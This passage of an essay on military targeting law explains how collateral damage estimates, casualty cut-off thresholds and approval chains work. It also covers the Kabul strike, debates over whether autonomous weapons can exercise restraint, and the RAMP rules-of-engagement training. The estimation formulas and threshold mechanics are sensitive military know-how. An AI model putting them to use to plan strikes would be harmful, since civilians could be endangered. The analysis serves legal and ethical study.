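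In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the identification question. The analyst who estimates the damage now only has to confirm that a colleague has established the target's identity, because identifying targets is not mainly the analyst's job. According to both editions, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets, yet the analyst's estimate depends on the identification being correct.

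### Five levels

The calculation has five levels, and an analyst stops at the lowest level that gives a "low" result. At level 1, the analyst outlines the target on an image and draws a margin around it wide enough to cover the effects of almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. If the margin contains nothing protected, and the target has no civilian use and poses no chemical or environmental hazard, commanders may use nearly any of those weapons.

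Otherwise the analyst narrows the choice of weapon. Level 2 assumes a precision-guided one. Level 3 specifies the warhead and fuze, since a bomb that buries itself before exploding throws fewer fragments. Level 4 accounts for how well nearby buildings withstand blast. Each level adds restrictions and usually shrinks the margin. Each restriction makes the attack more likely to fail or endanger the attackers. If civilians or their buildings are still inside the margin, the analyst goes to level 5 and estimates casualties.

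Like the hospital buffer in the earlier example, the margins cover misses and the reach of the warhead's effects. They also allow for error in the target's recorded position. Analysts combine this error with the weapon's inaccuracy by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If 90 per cent of weapons land within 8 metres of the aim point, and the recorded position is within 6 metres of the true one 90 per cent of the time, the combined figure is √(8² + 6²) = 10 metres.

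Some of the numbers reflect moral choices, as the warning distances at a checkpoint do. At the first three levels, the margin ends where a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. The Joint Chiefs evidently regard 10 per cent as a wartime figure, because the 2015 edition says the method accepts too much risk for training and should not be used there.

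Deciding whom to count is also partly a moral choice, but an analyst can apply the 2009 edition's rules without having an opinion about them. If a building serves both civilians and the military, and intelligence staff have not estimated who is inside, the rules count everyone there as a civilian. They also count people whom the enemy has forced to be human shields, but leave out volunteers because they treat them as taking part in the fighting.

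The method is easy to teach. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day course on the same five levels, now based on a 2024 edition of the instruction. Students must score 80 per cent on both a written and a practical examination, and may use a calculator for the practical. Schools in France, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material. Approved software can do the calculations, so most of this work is already in a form a machine can execute.

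### What the estimate leaves out

Analysts assume that the weapon will work and that the crew will deliver it as planned. They do not count people walking or driving past unless they can predict from intelligence that those people will be there. They also do not count the victims of secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off an ammunition store.

The instruction requires no estimate for tank guns, machine guns and many aircraft weapons. The December 2015 edition exempts the 105 mm aircraft gun, the largest on the type of gunship that had attacked the hospital in Kunduz two months earlier. Proportionality still applies to these weapons, but whoever fires them must judge it without a numerical estimate.

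When a target may soon disappear, a forward observer, an air controller or an aircrew can make a quick "field" estimate, usually by word of mouth. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that increases risk, and want a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain. The estimation method does not limit self-defence, so troops under fire do not have to wait for an estimate.

### What the threshold decides

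At level 5 the analyst multiplies three numbers for each building or open area:

*casualties* = *area affected* × *people per unit of area* × *casualty factor*

The casualty factor is the share of those people whom the attack is likely to harm. Take an invented strike on a command post in a crowded street, where the bomb affects 1,000 square metres of housing. There are 0.02 people per square metre, and the bomb kills half of those within the area:

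1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 expected deaths.

In a street a quarter as crowded, the same bomb would be expected to kill 2.5 people. If the threshold is 5, only the strike in the crowded street goes up the chain of command.

The threshold does not settle whether either strike should go ahead, because the formula leaves out the value of the target and so cannot show whether the harm is proportionate. Ten deaths may not be excessive if the post in the crowded street is directing rockets at a city, while 2.5 may be far too many if the post in the quieter street holds a single sentry.

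The 2015 edition defines its "casualty cut-off value" as a trigger for review. If the casualty estimate exceeds this value, the regional command must send the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated the decision. Otherwise, a lower-level commander may approve the strike but must still consider the law, the rules of engagement and the risk to his own troops.

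The real worksheet is cruder than the invented example. It counts the injured as well as the dead, and allows only two casualty factors. The factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings in the inner half of the danger radius, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half touches. With the same 1,000 square metres and 20 people, the estimate would be 20 casualties if the building were in the inner half and 5 if only the outer half touched it. If the threshold were 5, moving the aim point a few metres could determine whether a cabinet minister is told about the strike.

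Timing can have the same effect. The population tables give separate figures for day, night and special events, so a strike near a school might exceed the threshold at noon but not at midnight, and the analyst would then mark it "Night attack only". The rule then protects the children whether or not anyone involved thinks about them, provided the school really is empty at night.

### Who approves a strike

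The commander or official who can approve a strike is called its *target engagement authority*. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for military lawyers, describes the usual approval process in Afghanistan. A unit requested a strike, targeting staff at several headquarters worked on the estimate together, and a commander heard the result and approved or refused the strike. American aircraft operated under American rules and all others under different rules, so the choice of aircraft could change who had to approve an attack on the same house.

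More people review planned targets. Intelligence agencies vote on each one, but the vote is only advisory. A targeting board then checks whether the intelligence supports the target, whether hitting it would serve the commander's aims and whether the attack would be lawful.

*Sensitive targets* need approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense. A target is sensitive if its casualty estimate exceeds the cut-off value, but some targets with low estimates also qualify. The 2015 edition includes strikes near a border whose effects might cross it, and the 2009 briefing adds targets with potential political consequences. Intelligence officers, weapons specialists and lawyers contribute to the case, but one of the two politicians decides. Either may be considering the expected deaths, a neighbouring government's anger or both, and the referral rule does not specify how much weight to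 give each.

### How the thresholds moved

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians, The New York Times reported that July. They proposed over 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. The threshold may still have saved lives if planners changed or dropped other strikes to avoid asking.

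Judgments of military advantage were hardly more reliable. Human Rights Watch found that none of the 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders killed its intended target. An approver who weighs the deaths of 30 neighbours against the death of a general ought to consider how often such strikes fail to kill their target, but no casualty worksheet includes that rate.

The limits were much lower at the start of the war against Islamic State in 2014, then rose. USA Today reported in April 2016 that commanders could risk up to ten civilian casualties in some areas, where earlier rules had usually allowed none. The acceptable number varied with the target's value and location, which made the threshold more like a proportionality rule. General Lloyd Austin, who ran Central Command until 2016, was known to give commanders flexibility on the threshold when it was an obstacle, according to Defense Daily.

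The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, then an adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, later told Defense Daily that without such a number there is no "forcing mechanism" for discussing which casualties are acceptable. Her defence of the cut-off does not depend on the number being right, because senior officials have to discuss acceptable casualties before the war to set any number, and they can hardly say afterwards that the subject never came up.

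A threshold is also only as good as the estimates compared with it. The Pentagon says it regularly updates the estimation method using analysis of weapons and strikes. Critics quoted by Defense Daily want it to check whether the estimates are consistently too high or too low. Overestimates make commanders hold back unnecessarily, and underestimates send dangerous strikes to officers who should not be deciding them.

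Israeli limits in Gaza changed much faster. According to a New York Times investigation of December 2024, an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars the limit had sometimes been five and only rarely ten or more. In November 2023 the army halved the limit for some strikes on low-ranking fighters. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that in the first weeks of the war they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

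The Israeli military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. In response to the +972 report, it said officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and do not attack when the harm would be excessive.

If the intelligence officers are right, the numbers worked as allowances. An officer who was targeting a junior militant and expected 18 civilian deaths could decide by checking that estimate against the limit, without having to ask what killing that particular man would achieve. A table that pairs ranks with numbers of civilians does codify proportionality, and a simple program could apply it. But it allows as many civilian deaths for a militant who repairs radios as for one of the same rank who is about to launch a rocket.

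### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a residential courtyard. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the Americans had intelligence that another attacker might use such a car. They had followed the Corolla for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

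General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said on 1 September that the procedures had been correctly followed and that it was a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published evidence that Ahmadi had been carrying water containers, not explosives.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The team expected a bomber in a white Corolla, so they interpreted Ahmadi's stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for an attack. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but Said thought this was easy to miss in real time.

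The checklist offered little protection against such a mistake. The team thought it had identified its target. Officials told The New York Times that the drone operator had seen only one man greet the car and was reasonably certain that no women, children or other non-combatants would die. Because the expected civilian toll was zero, the strike could not have reached any threshold for more senior approval. Multiplying more carefully would not have helped either, because people had supplied the wrong inputs.

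Said recommended better information sharing, a review of how teams check for civilians, and a "red team" to challenge the prevailing view. An army can require someone to object before each strike, and investigators can check whether anyone did. But a good objection depends on a person noticing, for example, that water containers look much like containers of explosives from above.

### Codifying proportionality or assigning it

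The American documents give some support to the view that the chain of estimates and approvals codifies proportionality. The Joint Chiefs call the method a means of helping commanders obey the law of war. Their 2015 list of tasks for analysts includes explaining how "low" and "high" results at level 5 address "the legal imperative of proportionality". The Joint Staff briefing uses the word "codifies", but only about the process of making the estimate, which then supports the commander's own evaluation of risk.

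Most of the other wording suggests that the approval chain only settles who must judge. The 2009 instruction's explanation of level 5 restates the last of the five questions as whether the decision needs to go higher, and drops the part about excessive harm. The one-page checklist ends by comparing the estimate with the cut-off value and has no box for whether the harm is excessive. The 2015 edition adds that commanders should not treat the method as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly presents its estimation method as a decision-support tool and not a restrictive framework.

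This second reading fits the American texts better, but it understates what the drafters achieved. They have codified much of the duty to reduce harm, though not the decision about whether the remaining harm is worth inflicting. The law requires precautions where feasible, such as choosing a smaller warhead, setting the bomb to explode underground or waiting until a school is empty, and the estimation method turns these into steps that a trained clerk could follow.

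Assigning that decision to a senior official has moral value if he has more time, sees the whole campaign and has to answer for the result. Rumsfeld approved every request, which shows that seniority alone does not guarantee restraint. The arrangement is weaker still below the threshold, because a busy commander can easily treat a low estimate as permission to strike. If an army gave an autonomous weapon a threshold of 5 expected deaths and no other test, the weapon would bomb the lone sentry at an estimate of 2.5, without anyone having judged whether killing him justified those deaths.

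## The decision not to fire when the rules allow it

Most rules of engagement, like the law of armed conflict, permit force without requiring it, so a soldier may spare an enemy he is allowed to shoot. Once a commander had declared Iraq's forces hostile in 2003, American troops could shoot an Iraqi soldier asleep under a tree, but their rules-of-engagement card did not require them to.

A soldier who is allowed to fire sometimes also has a duty to. The American rules treat defending one's unit as an obligation as well as a right, and a superior can make firing a duty by ordering it. Without such an order, the soldier usually decides whether to shoot a lawful target and how long to wait first. The duty to take precautions requires some waiting, for instance to check who else is in a house, and the soldier may wait longer in the hope that the target will surrender. A soldier who is ordered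 to fire may still have to decide whether he must refuse.

A permission is an incomplete instruction for a machine. If the rules allow a drone to attack any of the 12 enemy soldiers it can detect, they still don't determine which ones it should attack, when, or whether it should attack at all. A person decides this according to his own aims and scruples, often without noticing, but a programmer has to write another rule. The simplest one, to attack whenever the rules allow it, turns every permission into an obligation.

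### Soldiers who held their fire

The standard illustration comes from Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which discusses five soldiers who declined to shoot an enemy they could lawfully have killed. One of them, George Orwell, saw a man jump out of a trench during the Spanish Civil War and run along the top of it, presumably with a message for an officer. The man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he held his fire partly because the trousers made the man "visibly a fellow-creature" rather than one of the "Fascists" he had come to shoot.

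At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather too much to notice that he was exposed. They debated whether to kill him and then scared him away. Their sergeant told them they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

Walzer accepts that the rules of war allowed all five to fire, but he still thinks their refusals go "to the heart of the war convention", because recognising someone's right to life means seeing him as a fellow creature whose life is worth as much as one's own. An army that judged its soldiers only by how often they broke the law would have nothing to record about these men, whether they fired or not.

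### The freedom to do otherwise

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) use these stories to object to autonomous weapons. They assume that the weapons may obey the law better than soldiers do, but still want a person to be able to intervene during each attack. They find the usual arguments for this incomplete. If only people may decide to kill, it is hard to say why a soldier's decision counts but the decision of those who programmed and deployed the weapon does not. Those who appeal to soldiers' compassion have to explain why soldiers' anger and cruelty don't cancel it out.

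Shany and Shereshevsky argue that as long as a person controls the weapon, he can choose not to fire, out of pity or even on a whim. That choice lets the soldier remain partly the author of his own life, and it lets the person in his sights hope to be spared. They regard both as parts of human dignity.

They also argue from the structure of the law, which treats killing in war as a compromise with bad circumstances and so never requires an attack on every lawful target. Machines that attacked every lawful target would use "the full extent of permissible force, all the time", which could make a war much bloodier without any violation of the law.

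This is a good reason to avoid one design. But a commander could send a drone with four missiles to stop only tanks, and it would not fire on the cooks and clerks it passed. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken their case, although its restraint would also be scripted. They saw few signs that any state planned to build one.

The argument from dignity has a different weakness. If what matters is that the target might be spared, a drone that spared one lawful target in ten at random would offer as much hope as a soldier who spared one in ten, yet hardly anyone would call the drone humane. People admire Orwell because he saw something about the man and responded to it, which is closer to Walzer's account than to a defence of choice for its own sake.

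### Heller's reply

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier. Real soldiers misread what they see, especially when tired or frightened. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that compassion does little to protect civilians, because most of those who die in combat are killed by mistake. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that puts the share in Afghanistan at 50 per cent. Bombardiers at 25,000 feet and rocket crews 50 miles from their targets also cannot see the faces of the people they attack. Heller weighs the civilians whom pity saves against those whom people kill on purpose. One monitoring project listed 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year were being killed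 deliberately.

He thinks mercy towards enemy soldiers is too rare to matter much, since about 90 per cent of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy in combat. But that figure does not measure mercy, because a soldier who fired on one occasion may have let someone go on another.

Heller also takes the sergeant's side about Anzio. He argues that the German might have gone on to execute prisoners, and that if enough soldiers spared the enemy, their army would lose, which would be a disaster if it was resisting an aggressor. In his 2025 answer to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he concludes that declining to kill lawful targets is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it. His examples don't establish that. The German might equally have been captured the following week without hurting anyone, and the soldiers who spared him could not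 know what he would do. The possible harm from sparing him has to be weighed against the certainty of his death if they had killed him.

Heller would allow an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it complied with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. If machines never reach that standard, he promises to join the campaign to ban them. But Shany and Shereshevsky have already granted that machines may reach it, so he can't answer them with evidence of soldiers' failings. They disagree with him about whether compliance is the right measure. Two armies might each take a town without breaking the law, one killing 1,000 enemy soldiers and the other 3,000, and they would score the same for compliance. Heller has his own reasons to care about the difference in deaths, since he judges weapons by their results and wants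 to reduce the unnecessary suffering of combatants.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in harm could outweigh the loss of choice. If machines would kill two civilians where soldiers would kill twelve, both sides might choose the machines. If the machines would kill eleven, Heller would still choose them, but Shany and Shereshevsky probably would not.

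### Discretion up to the last moment

*The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) makes the stronger claim that the law already requires continuing discretion. Lieblich presented the argument to a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in April 2016. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016) explains that modern wars mostly set powerful states against armed groups in places where no accountable government protects the civilians. The attacking state therefore has power over those civilians much like a government's power over its citizens, and should have similar duties towards them.

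Administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, forbids them to bind their discretion in advance. They must consider each case, partly out of respect for the person affected and partly because nobody can foresee complicated situations well enough to decide them beforehand. Lieblich reads the duty of constant care in the same way, as requiring a commander and his subordinates to keep considering the risk to civilians until they fire. A machine that cannot reflect on its own reasoning cannot do this. He also doubts that states would let machines make such decisions about their own citizens, and points out that a 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

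Lieblich argues that the programmer does use discretion when writing the program, but uses it too early. The commander who launches the weapon can't supply the missing discretion either, because a weapon he can predict completely is too simple to apply the law, and he hasn't really decided what a less predictable one does. Programming the weapon to stop when a situation is too complex would not help, since recognising such a situation itself takes discretion. An autonomous weapon may operate for hours while circumstances change, whereas a bullet, which also can't change course once fired, arrives almost at once. Landmines can wait much longer, but Lieblich takes that comparison as a point against mines.

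The legal premise is less secure than the rest. The law does not define constant care. An ICRC blog post (2018) quotes a study group that called it "a positive and continuous obligation" requiring due diligence. An army might meet that obligation by watching the weapon and recalling it when something changed, without a person deciding on every shot.

Administrative law also leaves more room for fixed rules than the argument suggests. In one case Lieblich cites, a British ministry refused investment grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords allowed this, provided that officials would still listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, an army could let a machine apply a fixed rule as long as someone could interrupt it with new information. Médecins Sans Frontières tried to interrupt the attack on its hospital in Kunduz this way, by telephone, while the gunship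 was firing.

The argument is weakest for enemy soldiers, whom the traditional law lets an attacker kill because of their status. Lieblich replies that the moral case for killing them depends on the threat they pose, and that someone must at least check whether a soldier is already out of the fight, though that check would not have protected Orwell's runner.

### Refusing an order

Armies do not expect soldiers to reconsider every order. In many countries, a soldier who obeys an illegal order has a defence in court unless the order was "manifestly unlawful". *Missing in Action* (Bassok 2016) lists the usual justifications for this defence, including that a soldier cannot analyse the law in the heat of battle and that his commander generally knows more about the situation.

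Bassok finds two different tests behind the word "manifestly": whether an order's illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding, and whether the order is morally repulsive. An Israeli military court applied the second test when it wrote of a black flag flying over such an order, and of unlawfulness "piercing the eye and revolting the heart". If a major tells his driver to exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour to get back to base for a routine activity, the order is obviously illegal but not morally repulsive.

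A soldier can also be appalled by an order that lawyers have approved. Israeli soldiers could have a Palestinian resident walk up to a neighbour's house and tell a suspected militant to come out, until Israel's Supreme Court ruled the practice illegal in 2005. The army's lawyers and the attorney general had approved it, so a soldier who reasoned about the law would have obeyed. Another soldier might have been appalled at sending an unarmed man where he could be shot. Bassok worries that legal clearance makes such reactions rarer, and that soldiers who see their targets only on a screen are less likely to have them. But the army said it had used the procedure hundreds of times, so revulsion had evidently not stopped the practice.

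Purves and colleagues argued that a machine without moral judgment could not resist an immoral order. Heller answers that engineers could program it never to attack anything it classified as a civilian, whoever gave the order. In Arkin's design, two people would have to give special permission to change such permanent constraints. Such a machine would be a real improvement on soldiers who massacre villagers when told to. But the constraints would not cover an order the programmers had failed to anticipate, and they would depend on the classification, which apparently went wrong at the school in Minab.

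In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard want machines to also refuse some lawful orders. They contrast the United States, where a soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, with Germany, where orders must also respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. Their machine would check the order against the law and then look for human failings behind it, such as revenge. They compare it to the anti-stall system that corrects a pilot's mistakes, but acknowledge that a faulty one led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max. Detecting revenge behind an otherwise lawful order would take at least as much interpretation as detecting hostile intent in a driver.

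### Restraint as a stricter rule

If restraint is valuable, a commander can order it, as McChrystal did in 2009, and a programmer could give a machine a similar limit.

Suppose soldiers come across 100 unready enemies and spare ten of them. A machine that held its fire at random one time in ten would spare as many on average, but it might shoot a man washing in a river and spare one calling in artillery. A better rule would forbid attacks on any soldier who was unarmed, alone and not carrying out a military task. That might spare 40. The man in the river would be much safer under this rule than with a one-in-ten chance of mercy, and he would have more reason for hope if he knew about it. A stricter rule can therefore spare more people than human restraint does on average.

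The rule would still have allowed Orwell to shoot the runner, because carrying a message is a military task. An exception for half-dressed messengers would spare him, but it would also spare one carrying the order for an attack, and an enemy who learned of it could exploit it. Orwell did not need to decide what to do about messengers in general, and a machine trained on many such decisions might not need to either.

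A soldier's reluctance to kill would have one advantage over even a rule that fitted every case, because headquarters cannot simply delete it. A fleet of machines would adopt looser limits with the next update, but a soldier who could not bring himself to shoot a bathing enemy would probably go on sparing bathers. His independence is also dangerous, because it lets him ignore rules that forbid killing.

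An army could let soldiers refuse to fire while restricting their freedom to attack. It could require both a machine's check and a person's consent before an attack, so that either could stop it. A soldier could then spare someone out of pity, but could not act on anger to kill anyone the machine recognised as protected. Heller would object that people overrule reliable machines and trust unreliable ones, and he wants people removed from the decision wherever the machine can be trusted. The veto would also lead to some deaths, since a few of the enemies spared would fight again. Waiting for consent would be too slow for a ship defending itself against incoming missiles, but missiles carry no one a soldier might want to spare.

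## How soldiers are trained to apply the rules

A soldier often has only seconds to decide whether to fire, and no time to read his rules-of-engagement card. In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, Martins (1994), a major who taught at the U.S. Army's law school, argued that the American military had overlooked this. He thought commanders were treating the rules as legislation, which they wrote, amended and enforced by prosecuting soldiers, when soldiers needed practice.

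Legislation works for people who have time and advice. A business executive who is unsure about a tax deduction can read the regulations and consult a lawyer, but an 18-year-old rifleman under fire can do neither. His rules may also differ from those of other units. Martins compared the standing self-defence rules of four American units and found that one let soldiers respond to "a clear demonstration of hostile intent", while another mentioned only returning fire.

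Martins wanted to prevent both hesitation and reckless shooting. In October 1983 a bomber drove a truck full of explosives into the Marine headquarters at Beirut airport, killing 241 marines and sailors. The rules on the sentries' cards required a loaded magazine in the rifle, but their commander had forbidden this at interior posts for fear of accidents. One sentry loaded his rifle as the truck came through but did not fire. An official commission partly blamed the rules for the marines' state of mind, though Martins accepts that the bomb would probably have caused heavy casualties even if it had exploded on the road outside.

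In Somalia ten years later, an American soldier named James Mowris killed an unarmed man who was running away. Mowris said he had fired a warning shot into the ground. A court-martial convicted him of negligent homicide, but his division commander set the conviction aside. The prosecution made some soldiers more cautious but did not teach them when to fire. A colonel who served there reported that some became reluctant to shoot even when someone was shooting at them.

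### RAMP

Martins took his remedy from weapons training. Soldiers clear a jammed M16 rifle by remembering the word SPORTS: slap the magazine, pull the charging handle, observe the chamber, release the handle, tap the forward assist and shoot. After enough repetition they can do it in a firefight. Martins cited psychologists' findings that people can hold only five to nine items in working memory and that under stress they look for familiar patterns. He therefore proposed four standing rules with a key word of their own:

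- **R, return fire.** Soldiers may always answer an attack with the force necessary to stop it, using aimed shots.
- **A, anticipate attack.** They may use force first, but only if they see clear indicators of hostile intent.
- **M, measure the force.** If time and circumstances permit, they use only as much as they need to protect lives and accomplish the mission.
- **P, protect.** They may use deadly force only to protect human life and any property their commander has designated.

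These rules are defaults. A commander changes the rule under a letter instead of issuing a new card for each mission. For example, the commander might add under A that soldiers may attack a particular militia on sight. McClung (2004), in *Law of Land Warfare and Rules of Engagement*, a colonel's review of Army doctrine and training, notes that the Army's manual for its lawyers recommended RAMP as a training device in 2000.

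The scheme requires soldiers to learn more than its four main rules. To judge hostile intent under A, the soldier considers six factors that spell SALUTE: size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment. Under M, he has a seven-step scale from a verbal warning to shooting to kill, with a key word, VEWPRIK, that is harder to remember. Including the four main rules, that makes 17 items, about twice what Martins thought working memory could hold, so the soldier would need to know most of them by habit.

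### A box and a pair of sunglasses

Martins wrote nine training scenarios based on real incidents. In one, a soldier is in the back of a vehicle stopped in a crowded market. Adults have reportedly been giving children grenades to use against the troops, so his commander has added to A that anyone who carries a grenade-sized object and ignores warnings should count as hostile. A boy holding a small box ignores the soldier's shouts, runs up and puts his arm into the back of the vehicle.

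R adds little, since nobody has attacked yet. Under A, the soldier considers what the boy is doing, how far away he is, and the size of the box. The boy is close enough for a grenade to kill everyone aboard but too far away to grab, he could drop one in a split second, and the box is the right size to hold one. Under M, stern looks and warnings have already failed, and there is no time for anything gentler. Under P, lives are at stake. The model answer is to shoot the boy.

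On 4 February 1993, a Marine sergeant in Mogadishu killed a boy who was carrying a box. An investigating officer concluded that the sergeant had acted appropriately. Nobody recovered the box, so it may have been harmless. A soldier could apply all four letters of the training mnemonic correctly and still kill a child who threatened nobody.

In a companion scenario, an unarmed boy reaches into a moving vehicle, snatches a soldier's prescription sunglasses and disappears into the crowd. P rules out deadly force because the glasses are not designated property, and A does not justify it because nothing suggests an attack. The model answer is to hold fire and ask later how to claim for the glasses. In the real incident, two days before the boy with the box died, Gunnery Sergeant Harry Conde fired buckshot from a grenade launcher and wounded two boys, one of them a bystander. A court-martial convicted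 him of assault.

### Is RAMP a code?

Martins meant RAMP to teach judgment, with "internal principles" in place of external rules. He quoted W. Hays Parks, an Army expert on the law of war, who thought no description could substitute for the judgment of the person on the scene. But Martins's proposed test looks much more like a code. An evaluator describes situations to the soldier and marks 12 responses pass or fail, and a single failure fails the whole task. To pass one of the 12, the soldier must decline to use deadly force over something like stolen sunglasses. Martins also wanted soldiers who applied the RAMP letters to get better marks than those who answered "it all depends".

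SPORTS is a fixed sequence that a machine could carry out. RAMP is modelled on METT-T, a list of things officers consider when they write orders: mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time available. METT-T does not specify what to order. R comes close to a rule, as does the part of P about property, but "clear indicators" in A is a standard, and SALUTE is a list of questions that does not specify which answers justify a shot. Martins himself warned that soldiers might treat such factors as a checklist that automatically permits them to fire. RAMP is therefore a short code that leaves its hardest term, "clear indicators", undefined, and the scenarios are supposed to teach soldiers how to apply it.

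Soldiers do learn things from the scenarios that the four sentences leave out. In one, set in a country resembling Panama in 1989, a soldier in a local army aims a machine gun at arriving Americans. The right answer is to hold fire, but someone who had learned only to shoot at anyone pointing a weapon would shoot. In another, based on Mogadishu, soldiers should shoot when three men behind a wall begin to raise their rifles towards a convoy.

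However, in both scenarios the commander has already told the soldiers how to interpret the weapon. In the first, he has said that aiming at Americans is not enough to show hostile intent, because local troops will do it by reflex. In the second, he has ordered his men to fire at armed people who appear near the road. The instruction about grenade-sized objects likewise tells soldiers how to interpret such an object in the market. According to Martins's notes, the real sergeant had heard the reports about grenades but had the same written rules as Conde, so he had to draw the conclusion himself. The training version is easier than the real case because someone has already turned the hardest judgment into a rule.

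### Practising on a screen

Martins wanted the Army to buy interactive video simulators like those the police used. American police departments had a financial reason to train well, since a city could owe damages if poor training led an officer to use excessive force. The Army's military police already had notes for 36 "shoot/don't shoot" scenes on laser disc.

A later Army system, the Engagement Skills Trainer 2000, shows soldiers a scene while they fire one of 11 simulated weapons with recoil and noise. The military police version included hostages and bystanders, but when McClung reviewed the system, the infantry version did not. He found a worse problem in two programs that units used to train for larger battles, where direct fire could not hit civilians if the operator had labelled them neutral. Troops could respond to an ambush in a busy street by shooting in all directions and never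 learn that they would have killed civilians.

Instructors can change one detail of a scene and see whether the trainee's response changes. In another of Martins's scenarios, an unarmed boy slips into a camp at night, takes a rifle magazine from a vehicle and runs. The guard may chase him but not shoot. If the boy had taken encryption equipment instead, the guard could have shot him as a last resort, because the commander had put that equipment on his list. A trainee can learn this distinction from the list alone, and it has more to do with protecting military secrets than with what the boy deserves.

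A score shows whether the trainee fired, at whom and how quickly, but not why. To learn why, instructors hold an *after-action review*, in which trainees discuss what they did. Martins thought these reviews essential because nobody can stop an exercise to ask each soldier what he is thinking. For example, he suggested asking a soldier who shot a guerrilla disguised as a priest what was going through his mind when he fired.

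Before an American brigade went to Kosovo in 2000, its soldiers rehearsed with people playing civilians and attackers. The soldiers fired on a "civilian" who had crossed the border by mistake, and they let a vehicle carrying a mock bomb into their living area. McClung reports that they discussed both errors and repeated the training until they met the standard.

### Experiments on shooting errors

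In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) studied whether people shoot the wrong person because of poor response inhibition, the ability to stop an action one has already begun. Labroots (2015) reports that 88 young adults took part, playing a shooting game on a Nintendo Wii. Participants who were worse at stopping themselves shot more civilians. A general tendency to act hastily did not predict these errors.

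Some volunteers then had three one-hour sessions on two inhibition tasks, while a comparison group practised visual search (Association for Psychological Science, *Itchy Trigger Finger?*). Afterwards, the inhibition group shot fewer civilians in a video game, and the search group did not improve. This is good evidence that the training itself helped, at least in the game. Duke Today (2015) reported that the researchers did not yet know how long the effect would last.

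Later results are mixed. *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, a randomised trial from 2023, used an online exercise in which people looked at five pictures and said as fast as possible whether anyone in them was holding a weapon, while ignoring a distraction. It found only limited evidence that the practice carried over to other tasks. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement of Inhibitory Control and Working Memory Training*, had more success with a simulation of aerial combat. After five days, people who had trained either inhibition or working memory had improved more than a control group. If both kinds of training work, the benefit may not come from inhibition alone.

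*Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, a 2021 study, tested training under more realistic conditions. Its 24 participants carried weapons with non-lethal ammunition and faced role-players. One role-player was aggressive and hostile, one was aggressive but unarmed, and one was passive and unarmed. Before the training, seven participants shot an unarmed person. Afterwards none did, and all 24 still shot the attacker. If the training had no effect, all seven changes would be in the same direction about once in 64 times. But the study had no control group, so the participants may have improved only because they knew what to expect.

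In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024) randomly assigned 52 German police cadets to training in where to look and what to attend to, or to a control group that did ordinary marksmanship practice. The cadets then responded to video scenes on an indoor range. Those with the attention training reacted faster and hit the attacker sooner. No cadet in either group shot anyone wrongly, even before the training, so the experiment could not show whether attention training prevents such mistakes. An earlier experiment, *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, found that live ammunition made cadets more cautious than they usually were with training weapons. This is a reason to doubt that error rates from video games apply to real shootings.

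These experiments show that training can improve performance on a simulator or a range, sometimes after only a few hours. They don't show that it saves civilians in war, because none of them tested people on patrol.

### Reflexes and moral judgment

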